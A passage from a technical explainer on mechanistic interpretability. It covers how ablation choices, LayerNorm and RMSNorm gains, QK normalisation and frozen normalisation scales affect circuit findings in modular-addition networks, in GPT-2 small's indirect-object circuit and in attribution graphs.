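$$a(x) = \bar a + \big(a(x) - \bar a\big)$$

Zero ablation removes both the constant part of an activation and its variation across inputs. Mean ablation removes only the variation, which is the only part that can carry information about the input. In LLaMA2, zero ablation has a large effect and mean ablation has a negligible one, which shows that later layers rely on the constant part but not on the variation.

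Mean ablation also avoids the problem that value-bias folding causes for zero ablation. Suppose a head writes 9, 10 and 11 to one entry of the stream on three texts. Zero ablation removes these values entirely, while mean ablation changes the stream by 1, 0 and $-1$. If an analyst moves a constant 8 from the head to the layer's output bias, the head writes 1, 2 and 3. Zero ablation now removes much less, but mean ablation still changes the stream by 1, 0 and $-1$. A researcher who uses zero ablation should therefore report whether the weights were folded.

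Mean ablation is a good way to find which components carry information about a circuit's input. It can't reveal a constant that the circuit needs, so a researcher who keeps only the components that matter under mean ablation must also keep the average outputs of the rest.

The average must also come from the right positions. Sun and colleagues replaced each massive activation with its average at the position where it occurs. In an average over all 4,096 positions of a text, a single activation of 2,557 would add only about 0.6, so replacing the activation with that average would be almost the same as setting it to zero.

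## Do results from simplified models hold in standard architectures?

Elhage and colleagues left layer normalisation out of their equations but not out of their models, so the circuits they described had formed with it in place. Other researchers drop a part from the model before training starts. Their equations can then be exact, but training may arrive at a circuit that a standard model would not have learned. (The LayerNorm-free GPT-2 falls in between, since its circuits formed with LayerNorm and adapted to its removal later. When Heimersheim made it, the other available language models without LayerNorm were tiny.)

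### Modular-addition networks

The standard example of a model simplified before training is the one-layer transformer in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained it, with four heads and 512 neurons, to add two numbers modulo 113, which means finding the remainder when the sum is divided by 113. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) used the same type of model, and *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes it as a transformer "with all unnecessary components removed".

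The network turns each number into angles. For a frequency $k$, the embedding represents $a$ by the sine and cosine of $2\pi k a/113$, and it does the same for $b$. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the sine and cosine for $a + b$. The output weights then give each candidate answer $c$ a logit proportional to

$$\cos\!\big(2\pi k (a + b - c)/113\big)$$

which is largest when $c$ is the correct answer. The main model uses five frequencies, and their peaks coincide only at that answer.

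Some of the omissions apply to the model and others only to the equations:

| Part | In the trained model | In the equations |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | no | no |
| Biases in the embedding, attention and unembedding | no | no |
| MLP input and output biases | yes | no |
| Path that carries the residual stream around the MLP layer | yes | dropped after a test |

Nanda and colleagues tested the last omission by setting the path to zero. Accuracy did not change, and the loss rose from 0.00000024 to 0.00000091, a large proportional increase from a tiny starting value.

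Leaving out the MLP biases is probably harmless too. The output bias adds a fixed amount to each answer's logit, but every answer is correct for exactly 113 of the 12,769 possible pairs, so favouring one would not help. A formula using only the five cosine waves, with no constant for each answer, explained 95 per cent of the variance in the logits and had a lower loss than the network. The input bias changes when neurons become active, but Nanda and colleagues analysed the recorded activations, which already include its effect.

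The account of this network is therefore well supported. It also held for other depths, moduli and amounts of training data, but we can't infer from those changes what the network would have learned with LayerNorm. The architecture can matter, since Zhong and colleagues found that some networks learn modular addition by an algorithm they called "pizza", rather than the "clock" algorithm above.

### How LayerNorm's gain changes the size of a circuit

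The most direct evidence on normalisation comes from *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026). Grokking is when a network fits its training data early but gets new examples right only much later. The paper's main model is a fully connected network, not a transformer. It has two hidden layers of 256 neurons and is trained on addition modulo 31. Each neuron outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise.

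To measure how many neurons a circuit uses, they took the length $a_j$ of each neuron's outgoing weight vector and computed the participation ratio for a layer of $n$ neurons:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j a_j\big)^2}{n \sum_j a_j^2}$$

Four neurons all of length 1 have a ratio of 1, and four with lengths 1, 1, 0 and 0 have a ratio of 0.5. Multiplying the ratio by $n$ gives an effective number of neurons.

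They then put a normalisation after the weights of each hidden layer and trained the network again. The table gives averages over five runs for the first hidden layer. A neuron counts as nearly unused if the length of its outgoing weight vector is less than a tenth of the layer's average.

| Normalisation | Participation | Effective neurons | Nearly unused | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.611 | 156 | 81 | 99.3% |
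| LayerNorm | 0.356 | 91 | 164 | 100% |
| Batch normalisation | 0.808 | 207 | 42 | 100% |

LayerNorm concentrated the circuit in fewer neurons, and the accuracy gives almost no sign of it.

Dividing by the scale was not the main cause of the drop in participation. When Sager and colleagues normalised only the first hidden layer, participation fell to 0.094 with either LayerNorm or RMSNorm. It was 0.099 with a trainable gain and bias but no normalisation. With LayerNorm but no trainable gain, it was 0.53 to 0.58, not far below the network with neither.

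The version with a gain and bias but no division is the most revealing, because those parameters are redundant. They fold into the layer before them:

$$\gamma \odot (Wx + b) + \beta = \mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,W x + (\gamma \odot b + \beta)$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary linear layer, so this network can compute exactly the same functions as one without the gain. An analyst could fold the gain into the weights after training without changing any predictions. But training with the gain left an effective 25 neurons out of 256, compared with about 156 without it.

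Sager and colleagues attribute the difference to weight decay, which shrinks every neuron's weights. The gradient counteracts this if the neuron helps to lower the loss, but a neuron falls out of use when its gradient is small compared with the decay. A trainable gain gives each neuron another parameter that decays. The neuron's influence depends on its gain multiplied by its outgoing weights, so the gradient on each is proportional to the other. When one shrinks, so does the gradient that keeps the other large.

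They tested this by adjusting the decay of each neuron's gain and outgoing weights to the size of its gradient. Participation rose to 0.997 with LayerNorm still in place. This is good evidence that the concentration came from how the gain decays.

The gain also affects the circuits that researchers extract by pruning (removing neurons until accuracy drops). In a wider network with 2,048 neurons per layer, pruning to 95 per cent accuracy left 33 to 98 neurons, or 14 to 22 when each neuron had a decaying gain. The measured size of "the circuit for modular addition" therefore depends partly on a parameter that disappears from the folded equations.

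It is less clear how far this applies to transformers. In a pre-norm transformer, the gain multiplies the entries of the residual stream before they reach the MLP weights. A shrinking gain therefore weakens one input to every neuron rather than switching off a single neuron. Sager and colleagues also trained a transformer modelled on Nanda's, apparently with LayerNorm added, but its MLP layer had a participation of 0.955, so there was no concentration to explain.

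A version with 4,096 neurons, trained on addition modulo 31, did have a concentrated circuit. Participation was 0.609 when the optimiser decayed every parameter, including LayerNorm's gain and bias. When it decayed only the weight matrices, participation was 0.82 according to the paper's appendix and 0.91 according to its main text. Here the decay acted differently, through a small constant in the Adam optimiser that matters when gradients are tiny.

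None of these figures shows that LayerNorm changes the algorithm. Sager and colleagues compared many training methods without normalisation, and every one that generalised produced the same angle-based procedure, though the circuits varied widely in size. A claim that a network adds by rotating angles is therefore more likely to hold in another model than a claim that it uses 30 neurons to do so.

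### Gains in language models

The gain in RMSNorm also matters when training language models, even though it adds nothing to what they can compute. In *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-style models of 120 million parameters with and without the gain. Removing it raised the final loss by about 0.028, or by 0.015 after they retuned the learning rate. In their billion-parameter model, the gains make up fewer than one in 10,000 parameters.

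Their explanation is that the gain speeds up learning. Take a single weight $w$ with a gain $\gamma$, so that the effective weight is $a = \gamma w$, and suppose its ideal value is $a^*$. Without the gain, training in very small steps moves $a$ at a rate of $a^* - a$. With the gain, the rate is

$$(\gamma^2 + w^2)(a^* - a)$$

If training starts from $\gamma = 1$ and $w = 0$, then $\gamma^2 - w^2$ stays equal to 1. The multiplier starts at 1 and grows with the weight. When $w$ reaches 1, $\gamma^2$ is 2 and the effective weight changes three times as fast as it would without the gain.

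This result fits reasonably well with the 2019 comparison in which LayerNorm without a gain or bias was no worse on six of eight datasets. A difference of 0.015 is small and could easily go undetected on other tasks.

Wang and colleagues also point out that the published training code for OLMo, nanoGPT and Qwen differs in whether it applies weight decay to the gains. They recommend applying it to gains that are directly followed by a linear layer, because doing so lowered the loss. The evidence from modular addition suggests that this choice could also affect how many neurons a circuit uses, but Wang and colleagues measured only loss and did not examine circuits.

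Training choices affect how many neurons a small language model uses. In a GPT-2-style model with 30 million parameters, Sager and colleagues found that 24 per cent of MLP neurons were nearly unused after training with Adam and an ordinary penalty on large weights. With AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the gradient, the share was 0.9 per cent. Both models had LayerNorm, so models with the same architecture can have circuits of different sizes. Normalisation is therefore only one possible reason for a difference in circuit size between two models.

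### QK normalisation

The shortened equations from 2021 also have to describe architectures that their authors did not study. QK normalisation, which Qwen3 and OLMo 3 use, changes the attention score itself. Leaving out the gains and constant factors, the score between positions $i$ and $j$ becomes

$$\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\lVert q_i \rVert\,\lVert k_j \rVert}$$

As with the normalisation scales at the two positions, dividing by the query length $\lVert q_i \rVert$ only makes the attention sharper or flatter, while dividing by the key length $\lVert k_j \rVert$ can change which key gets the most attention.

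Suppose a query of length 4 has dot products of 6 and 4 with two keys, whose lengths are 3 and 1. Without QK normalisation, the first key gets 88 per cent of the attention. With it, the scores become 0.5 and 1, and the first key gets 38 per cent. An analyst who read only the dot products from the weights would wrongly conclude that the first key gets more attention.

In *QK-Normed MLA*, Han, Zhao and colleagues (2026) worked out how much of the query and key normalisation can be folded into the weights. They wanted to save memory, but the same algebra applies to analysis. The learned gains are constants, so they can be folded into the weights that produce the dot product. The lengths of the query and key vectors depend on the input, so they remain as one number for each query and one for each key. These lengths must be calculated without the gains, because the model measures them before it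 applies the gains.

QK normalisation removes one difficulty. In an ordinary pre-norm model without biases, the attention score also depends on the normalisation scales of the residual stream at both positions. Halving the normalisation scale at one position doubles the query or key there, but it also doubles the length that QK normalisation divides by, so the change cancels (apart from the effect of $\epsilon$). The only scales left in the score are the lengths of the raw queries and keys.

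If the model adds no position vectors to the stream, each token has a fixed query length and a fixed key length in every first-layer head, so an analyst can calculate these lengths in advance. Dividing the rows and columns of the token-to-token score table by these lengths makes the table exact again. Rotary positions do not interfere, because rotating a vector leaves its length unchanged.

This is no longer possible in later layers, where a key is the sum of contributions from many components. Contributions of $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 4)$ have lengths 3 and 4, but their sum has length 5. So the analyst has to record the length in a particular run and freeze it, just as with the ordinary scale.

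There are also many more scales to record. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters and no biases in its linear layers. Each of its 60 layers has 48 query heads that share 8 key heads, so QK normalisation alone computes 3,360 scales at every token position. GPT-2 small computes 25 in total.

### What query and key lengths contribute

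QK normalisation may change how a model works if query and key lengths carry information. While developing a faster way to search keys in *Sparse Attention as a Range Searching Problem*, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2026) found that keys in trained transformers differ considerably in length. They warn that forcing the keys to equal length changes the attention scores a model was trained to use.

In *Large Language Models Without QK-Normalization*, Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026) tested whether differences in key length between texts help prediction. In a model with 190 million parameters, they swapped key lengths between texts, always at the same position. Every key kept its direction, and the set of lengths stayed the same. The loss rose by 0.188, an increase of about 21 per cent in perplexity. In a matching model with QK normalisation, the loss rose by only 0.00012.

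The second figure is mostly a check on the method, since QK normalisation had already made the lengths nearly equal. The first figure shows that the ordinary model relies on each key having the right length. That figure may overstate how much information the lengths carry, because the swap also creates combinations of length and direction that never occurred in training.

Losing this signal doesn't seem to harm models with QK normalisation. Tao and colleagues compared the two designs at five sizes. QK normalisation had the lower validation loss at 190 million parameters (4.10 against 4.19) and at 370 million (3.52 against 3.54). The losses were equal at 760 million and one billion, and at seven billion the loss with QK normalisation was 0.01 higher. A model trained without the signal must either express the same information through the directions of its queries and keys or work without that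 information.

Models with similar losses can therefore have different attention circuits. A head in GPT-2 can draw attention to a token from many different queries by giving it a long key. Qwen3 uses QK normalisation, which prevents a head from using key length this way, so the head would have to point the key in a direction that suits many queries. In GPT-2 small's attention sink, a few very large entries produce a high score for the first position. An attention sink in a model with QK normalisation would need a different explanation.

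In *QUEST*, Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues (2026) built a toy task to study these lengths. Each input is a list of vectors, one of which is drawn from a different distribution. A one-layer transformer has to find that vector and report the answer stored with it. In about half the training examples, the vector also lies close to a fixed point, which the model can learn to recognise as a shortcut. A model that learns only this shortcut fails on the other half.

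They trained each kind of attention with 30 combinations of settings, five versions of the data and five starting points. A run succeeded if it scored over 90 per cent on both training and test data. Models with normalised queries and keys almost never succeeded. QUEST, which normalises only the keys, succeeded 58 per cent of the time.

Govindarajan and colleagues attribute the failures to lost information, since the length of the unusual vector helps identify it. That can't be the whole explanation, because QUEST also discards key lengths. It does keep the query's length, which lets each token control how sharply it attends. The experiment is better evidence that this control is useful than that key lengths are useful.

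With ordinary attention, some runs failed on the task because the keys that matched the shortcut kept growing longer. These keys attracted most of the attention, so the model never learned the general rule. Key length can carry useful information, as the swapping experiment showed, but it can also make a misleading pattern persist.

The differences are much smaller on a realistic task. In small image classifiers trained on ImageNet, ordinary attention reached 72.6 per cent accuracy and QUEST reached 73.4 per cent. Three versions of QK normalisation scored between 71.6 and 72.5 per cent.

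### Layers that normalise their outputs

Trinity Large normalises the output of every attention layer, as do Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, so what one head adds to the residual stream depends on the other heads in its layer. If $h_1, \dots, h_m$ are the vectors that the heads in a layer produce, the layer adds

$$\gamma \odot \frac{h_1 + h_2 + \dots + h_m}{\mathrm{RMS}(h_1 + h_2 + \dots + h_m)}$$

Suppose a layer has two heads that produce $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 4)$. For simplicity, the normalisation divides their sum by its length, which is 5, and has no gain. The heads then contribute $(0.6, 0)$ and $(0, 0.8)$. If a researcher ablates the second head, the divisor drops to 3 and the first head's contribution grows by two thirds, to $(1, 0)$, although its output before normalisation is unchanged.

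This resembles self-repair through the final normalisation, but it happens inside the layer, before any later component reads the output. It also affects the weight tables. In a table that shows how much attending to one token raises the logit of another, the entries now have to be divided by a number that depends on where every other head in the layer attends. Freezing this divisor at its recorded value still gives an exact breakdown of one run.

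The gain does not fold into the neighbouring weights here. The output matrix comes before the division, so changing its weights would also change the divisor. Later layers read the stream, which also contains every other component's output, so their weights cannot absorb a gain that applies to only one layer's output. Doubling the output matrix has no effect, so only the gain directly controls how much the layer adds. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found that letting these gains decay made their models worse, whereas decaying the gains that do fold helped.

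Output normalisation also limits what an attention sink can do. In an ordinary model, a head can add almost nothing by attending to a token whose value vector is close to zero. If both heads in the example did this and produced $(0.03, 0)$ and $(0, 0.04)$, the normalisation would scale them up to $(0.6, 0)$ and $(0, 0.8)$. One head's output can still be small relative to the others', but the layer's combined output cannot stay close to zero unless it is so small before normalisation that $\epsilon$ dominates the divisor.

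## How to test a finding on the full model

A finding made with shortened equations is a hypothesis about a model that still has its biases and normalisation. A researcher can test it with a sequence of checks, starting with quick ones that mostly catch errors in the analysis and moving on to interventions on the full model. The example below is a claim about one attention head in GPT-2 small, which is part of the best-studied circuit in a language model.

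### The claim and its circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains how GPT-2 small performs the indirect object identification (IOI) task. For example, the right way to complete "After Mary and John reached the shop, John handed a drink to" is "Mary". The circuit has 26 attention heads. Duplicate token heads detect that the second "John" repeats an earlier name, and induction heads do the same with help from previous token heads. S-inhibition heads move this information to the last position, where it reduces the name movers' attention to "John". The name movers then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Two negative name movers make "Mary" less likely, and eight backup name movers take over if the main ones are missing.

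Head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero) is one of the three name movers. The claim to test is that it raises the logit of the right name relative to the wrong one at the last position.

The claim has to specify a measure, here the difference between the right name's logit and the wrong one's, because normalisation affects some measures more than others. Over 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues found that the right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average, and that it was higher 99.3 per cent of the time. The right name's average probability was only 49 per cent. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives GPT-2 small's accuracy on the task as 79.7 per cent, probably because it used a stricter criterion, such as the right name having a higher logit than every other token.

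| Check | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|
| Compare folded and original weights | The probabilities differ by more than rounding error, so evidence from the folded weights is about a different model |
| Measure the scale across prompts | The head's average contribution changes sign once each prompt's own scale divides it |
| Replay recorded scales | The logits change, so any frozen-scale results are unreliable |
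| Intervene with the scale frozen and recomputed | Removing the head's contribution lowers the lead only when the scale is frozen |
| Restore omitted terms | The head's preference for the right name disappears |
| Patch the unmodified model | Copying in the head's output from a "Mary" prompt lowers Mary's lead |
| Repeat on another architecture | No similar head appears, which refutes a general claim but not the one about GPT-2 small |

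### Checking the folding and the scales

The folding check compares the original and folded models' probabilities at every position, including the first token. If the software has centred the unembedding matrix, the logits can differ even when the folding is correct, though the difference between any two tokens' logits should still match. Running the comparison at 32-bit precision or higher keeps rounding errors small. A match shows that the algebra and the code are right, but it isn't evidence about what any head does.

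The next step is to record the normalisation scales on the prompts used for the finding. The scales at first tokens should be summarised separately because those tokens have much longer vectors. For example, if a 15-token prompt has a scale of 100 at the first token and 10 at each of the other 14, the mean is 16 and the standard deviation is 22, and all of that variation comes from the first token.

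For head 9.9, the final scale at the last position matters most. Dividing by it can change the sign of the head's average contribution across prompts, even though it can't change the sign on any single prompt. Suppose the head's unscaled output favours the right name by 3 on one prompt and the wrong name by 2 on another, so the average is $+0.5$. If the scales are 30 and 10, the contributions become $+0.1$ and $-0.2$, and the average becomes $-0.05$.

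Wang and colleagues left out the final normalisation when they tested whether each name mover head's attention to a name correlated with the dot product of the head's output and that name's row of the unembedding matrix. They found a correlation above 0.81. They acknowledge in a footnote that the dot products are not properly scaled, but report that approximate corrections were complicated and gave similar results.

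Checking that the layer normalisation scale barely varies between prompts can't show that freezing it is safe, because the scale may still change when a researcher removes a head.

To check that the software puts each recorded scale back in the right place, one can replay the scales on an unchanged run, which should give the same logits. Gong and colleagues did this before their frozen-scale search for backup heads. A mismatch points to a bug, such as scales from the wrong position or a missing $\epsilon$. However, the logits will also match if the replay code never runs. To rule that out, one can double the recorded final scale and check that the logits halve, apart from the constant from the final LayerNorm's bias.

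### Removing the head's contribution

Wang and colleagues found the name movers with a method they call path patching, which measures a head's effect on the output without letting other heads respond. To apply it to head 9.9, they:

1. ran the model on an IOI prompt and on a version with three unrelated names, and recorded both runs;
2. ran the IOI prompt again with head 9.9's output taken from the other version and all other heads held at their original outputs;
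3. let the MLP layers and normalisations recompute as usual, and measured the change in the lead.

On average over more than 200 pairs of prompts, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 each caused a large drop in the lead. Heads 10.7 and 11.10, the negative name movers, caused a large rise. The original evidence for head 9.9 therefore already accounts for changes in the scale.

Only four of GPT-2 small's 25 normalisations can affect the result, because the other heads' outputs are fixed. These are the ones in front of the last three MLP layers and the final one. Repeating the test with those four scales frozen shows how much of the drop depends on them. Freezing only the final scale would separate its part from the MLP layers' part. (Path patching lets the MLP layers respond, so it measures something broader than the direct effect as defined earlier.)

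Removing a head would have to change the final scale a lot to overturn the claim. Suppose head 9.9 supplies 1.0 of the 3.56 lead, and everything else supplies 2.56. If removing the head lowers the scale by 2 per cent, the rest grows by 0.05, and the lead falls by 0.95 instead of 1.0. For the lead not to fall at all, the rest would have to grow by 39 per cent, which would require a 28 per cent drop in the scale. A single head is unlikely to have that much effect on the length of the stream.

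This check supports the claim that head 9.9 contributes to the lead, but not that the model needs it. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers and let the other heads respond, the lead fell by only 5 per cent. (The figures of Gong and colleagues amount to a fall of 11 per cent.)

### Restoring the omitted terms

Some of the omitted constants average out of the right name's lead over the wrong one if each name is the right answer as often as the wrong one. This is true of the final LayerNorm's bias, and roughly true of the constant that head 9.9's value bias produces.

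A query bias could matter more, because it can make a head favour certain tokens whatever the query. Wang and colleagues have good evidence that it doesn't explain why head 9.9 attends to "Mary". When they replaced the S-inhibition heads' signals to the name movers' queries, attention moved from "Mary" to the first "John". The query-bias term doesn't depend on those signals, so it cannot account for the shift. When they copied in S-inhibition outputs with the roles of the names fully reversed, the lead went from 3.55 to $-3.16$.

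The MLP layers are harder to leave out. The model could still do the task when any single MLP layer other than the first was removed, but not when all the MLP layers after the first were removed together. An explanation based only on attention heads is therefore incomplete.

Restoring terms one at a time can miss effects that need two terms together. In the earlier example of a query bias, the order of the two keys reversed only when the bias terms and a larger query scale were both present. A researcher should therefore also remove each term in turn from the full equation, which in this example would show that the reversal needs both.

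### Patching the unmodified model

Ordinary activation patching doesn't use the shortened equations, so it tests the finding independently. For head 9.9, the researcher runs a second prompt with the second "John" changed to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. Copying head 9.9's output from the original prompt into this run should raise Mary's logit relative to John's.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend this kind of swap between similar tokens. The main alternative is to add random noise to a token's embedding. They tested both methods on the IOI circuit, patching one head at a time and counting a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. Swapping tokens detected one of the three name movers, whether they measured the lead or the right name's probability. Adding noise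 detected one when they measured the lead and none when they measured the probability. Noise also made head 0.10 appear to harm performance, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states that never occur in normal use. Normalisation could contribute. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the embeddings, so adding it makes a typical embedding about $\sqrt{1 + 9} = 3.2$ times as long. The first LayerNorm then shrinks the original embedding by about the same factor (ignoring the position vector). Swapping one name for another avoids this.

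If patching head 9.9 alone did not detect it, that would not refute the claim, because this method missed two of the three name movers even in its recommended form. Zhang and Nanda conclude that finding the whole circuit requires path patching and a lot of manual inspection. But a clear effect in the wrong direction would be a serious problem for the claim.

### New prompts

A simplified account can reproduce a model's output on one set of prompts and still be wrong about how the model works. Friedman and colleagues warned in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) that simplified proxies can match a model on familiar data but diverge from it on new data.

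Wang and colleagues kept the 26 heads of their circuit and replaced every other head's output with an average. The model retained 87 per cent of its lead, but a smaller circuit without the backup and negative name movers did about as well, so this result can't show which account is more complete. They then searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently. In the worst case, the two leads differed by 3.09, almost as large as the original lead.

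New prompts can test an account more severely if the account predicts where the model will fail. The circuit works by finding the repeated name, so repeating both names should disrupt it. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last one. The lead fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model ranked the wrong name higher 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the inserted sentence was about John instead, the lead was 3.64, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the drop. This supports the circuit as a whole but doesn't isolate the role of head 9.9.

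Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, give an example of a simplified account that seems to work. They split the weight matrices of a four-layer model with RMSNorm into thousands of simple pieces. On "The princess lost her crown", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586, which rises to 0.895 with only six pieces active. The same six pieces also predict "her" after "The lady lost".

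The six pieces form two pathways, one carrying the information that a princess is female and the other detecting the verb. When Bushnaq and colleagues switched on the omitted pieces to varying degrees, chosen by an optimiser to do as much damage as possible, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. An account with 150 pieces, selected to withstand this test, kept the probability at 0.443. Leaving out all the other pieces at once had hidden the parts of the model that suppress other predictions.

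The same could happen with biases and normalisation scales, so it is worth testing a finding with several combinations of the omitted terms. Bushnaq and colleagues made their test deliberately harsh, though, and they don't think a correct account must survive every possible combination.

### Other architectures

Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at GPT-2 Medium. Like GPT-2 small, it has a few heads that strongly affect the output directly, but not all of them attend to the two names. Both models have biases and LayerNorms, so comparing them tests the effect of size more than the effect of the simplifications.

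The LayerNorm-free GPT-2 small is a closer match, because fine-tuning started from the original weights and head 9.9 still has a counterpart. If that head raised the right name's lead in the fine-tuned control but not in the LayerNorm-free version, its role would probably depend on LayerNorm. Llama and Qwen3 have no head that corresponds to 9.9, so the researcher would have to search again for heads that copy the right name. Finding them would support a general claim about how language models do the task, but failing to find any would not refute the claim about GPT-2 small.

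### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs are now the main method that relies on frozen normalisation scales. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced them in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) to trace how a model reaches one prediction on one prompt. Anthropic has since released open-source tools and used them on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. According to Neuronpedia, researchers from several organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have replicated and extended the work.

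The method starts by replacing the MLP neurons, which often respond to many unrelated things, with "features" that are easier to interpret. A network called a cross-layer transcoder learns these features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The transcoder is trained to reproduce the original MLP outputs while using few features at a time. The resulting replacement model keeps the original attention layers and uses the transcoder in place of the MLP layers.

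The replacement model for an 18-layer model, built with a transcoder of 10 million features, made the same top prediction as the original on 50 per cent of prompts. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, so it left out the easiest cases.

Since half the predictions differ, Ameisen and colleagues build a corrected version for each prompt, called the local replacement model. They freeze the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their recorded values, and add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP output. If the MLP writes 2.0 to some entry and the features supply 1.7, the error term is 0.3. All activations and logits then match the original exactly, but this isn't evidence that the features are right, because the match would be just as exact if the features supplied nothing and the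 error term were 2.0.

With everything else frozen, the input to any feature is a simple sum of contributions from earlier features, token embeddings and error terms. The contribution from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the combined weight of all the direct paths between them. These contributions are the edges of the graph. A pruning step then removes most of the features and edges that have little influence on the prediction.

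The graph shows what information the attention heads moved, but not why they attended where they did. On the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model completes the acronym with "DAG", and the word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly by changing where heads attend, which the graph leaves out. For the same reason, the graph omits any effect of a query bias or a normalisation scale on attention.

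### Testing an attribution graph

To test a graph, Ameisen and colleagues change some features in the original model and check whether other features and the output respond as predicted. In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger model, added 36 and 59. The graph has separate pathways for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the final 6 in 36 disrupted the last-digit pathway and changed the answer from 95 to 98, while the features for approximate size stayed mostly intact.

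These tests keep the attention patterns at their recorded values, so they can't detect effects that occur through changes in attention. A graph could pass them and still be misleading about how the whole model responds when attention can change too.

Ameisen and colleagues also ranked pairs of features in two ways, by their influence in the graph and by the effect of an actual ablation, and the rankings had a correlation of 0.72. They then made the same changes in the local replacement model and in the original model. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4.

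The disagreement grew over further layers. The direction of the changes gradually became less accurate, but their size could become very inaccurate, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this happens because the local replacement model lacks working normalisation denominators.

Freezing the normalisation denominators could plausibly cause a large error. Suppose the residual stream has length 10, and an intervention adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to it. With the denominator frozen at 10, the next layer receives a change of length 1. In the original model, the stream's length rises to 14.1, so the added vector is scaled to 0.71. The frozen version therefore overstates it by 41 per cent. If an overstatement of just 20 per cent per layer compounded, it would reach a factor of about 6 after ten layers. Restoring the denominators in the local replacement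 model, with everything else still frozen, would show how much of the error comes from freezing them.

An attribution graph is more reliable for identifying which features matter, and the direction of their effects, than for predicting how strongly the model will respond several layers after a large change.

### A test with attention and normalisation running

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) adapts attribution graphs to FLUX.1[schnell], a transformer that generates images from text in a few denoising steps. It freezes only the denominator of LayerNorm and keeps the mean subtraction active because that step is linear.

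They also collect the biases and other fixed terms into one constant for each target feature and leave it out of the graph. Leaving it out is reasonable when dividing credit among the inputs, but the constant can determine whether the feature is active. If the inputs contribute 2 and the constant is $-3$, the feature stays off. The constant can also vary between prompts because it includes shifts that depend on the denoising step and on a summary of the prompt. Researchers should therefore include it when they compare graphs for different prompts.

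The graphs account for features in the text half of the model better than for those in the image half. After pruning, earlier features supply 84 per cent of a text feature's input (not counting the constant), but only 46 per cent of an image feature's. Error terms make up another 30 per cent for image features.

Mazur and colleagues test more of the model with their interventions than Ameisen and colleagues do. When Mazur and colleagues change a feature, the transcoder replaces only the MLP layer that contains it. All other layers run as usual, including attention, normalisation and 38 later blocks that the graph doesn't cover. People then judged the images without knowing which intervention had been used.

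One experiment used objects that the model tends to draw in the wrong colour, such as a white stop sign that comes out red. Mazur and colleagues suppressed the feature for red together with three other features, which they chose by different methods, and generated 240 images for each method.

| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
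| Red feature and three that are often active with it | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Red feature and three chosen from the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The difference in colour between the last two rows is not statistically significant, so the graph's main advantage is that it damaged fewer objects. But it failed completely on one prompt, a blue strawberry, where suppressing the features destroyed the object in all 30 images.

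These results show that the graph can identify useful features in a model that is otherwise running normally. They don't confirm the sizes of its edges, because the interventions multiplied the features' activity by $-80$, a change far too large for the frozen denominators to remain accurate.

Mazur and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other image models, with a vision-language model as the judge. Features chosen from the graph corrected 81.9 per cent of the images that had shown the wrong colour in FLUX.1[dev] and 65.7 per cent in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Features chosen because they are often active together corrected 62.7 and 41.4 per cent. The graph-based method therefore kept its advantage in a model from a different developer, but it also destroyed a third of the objects in that model's images.
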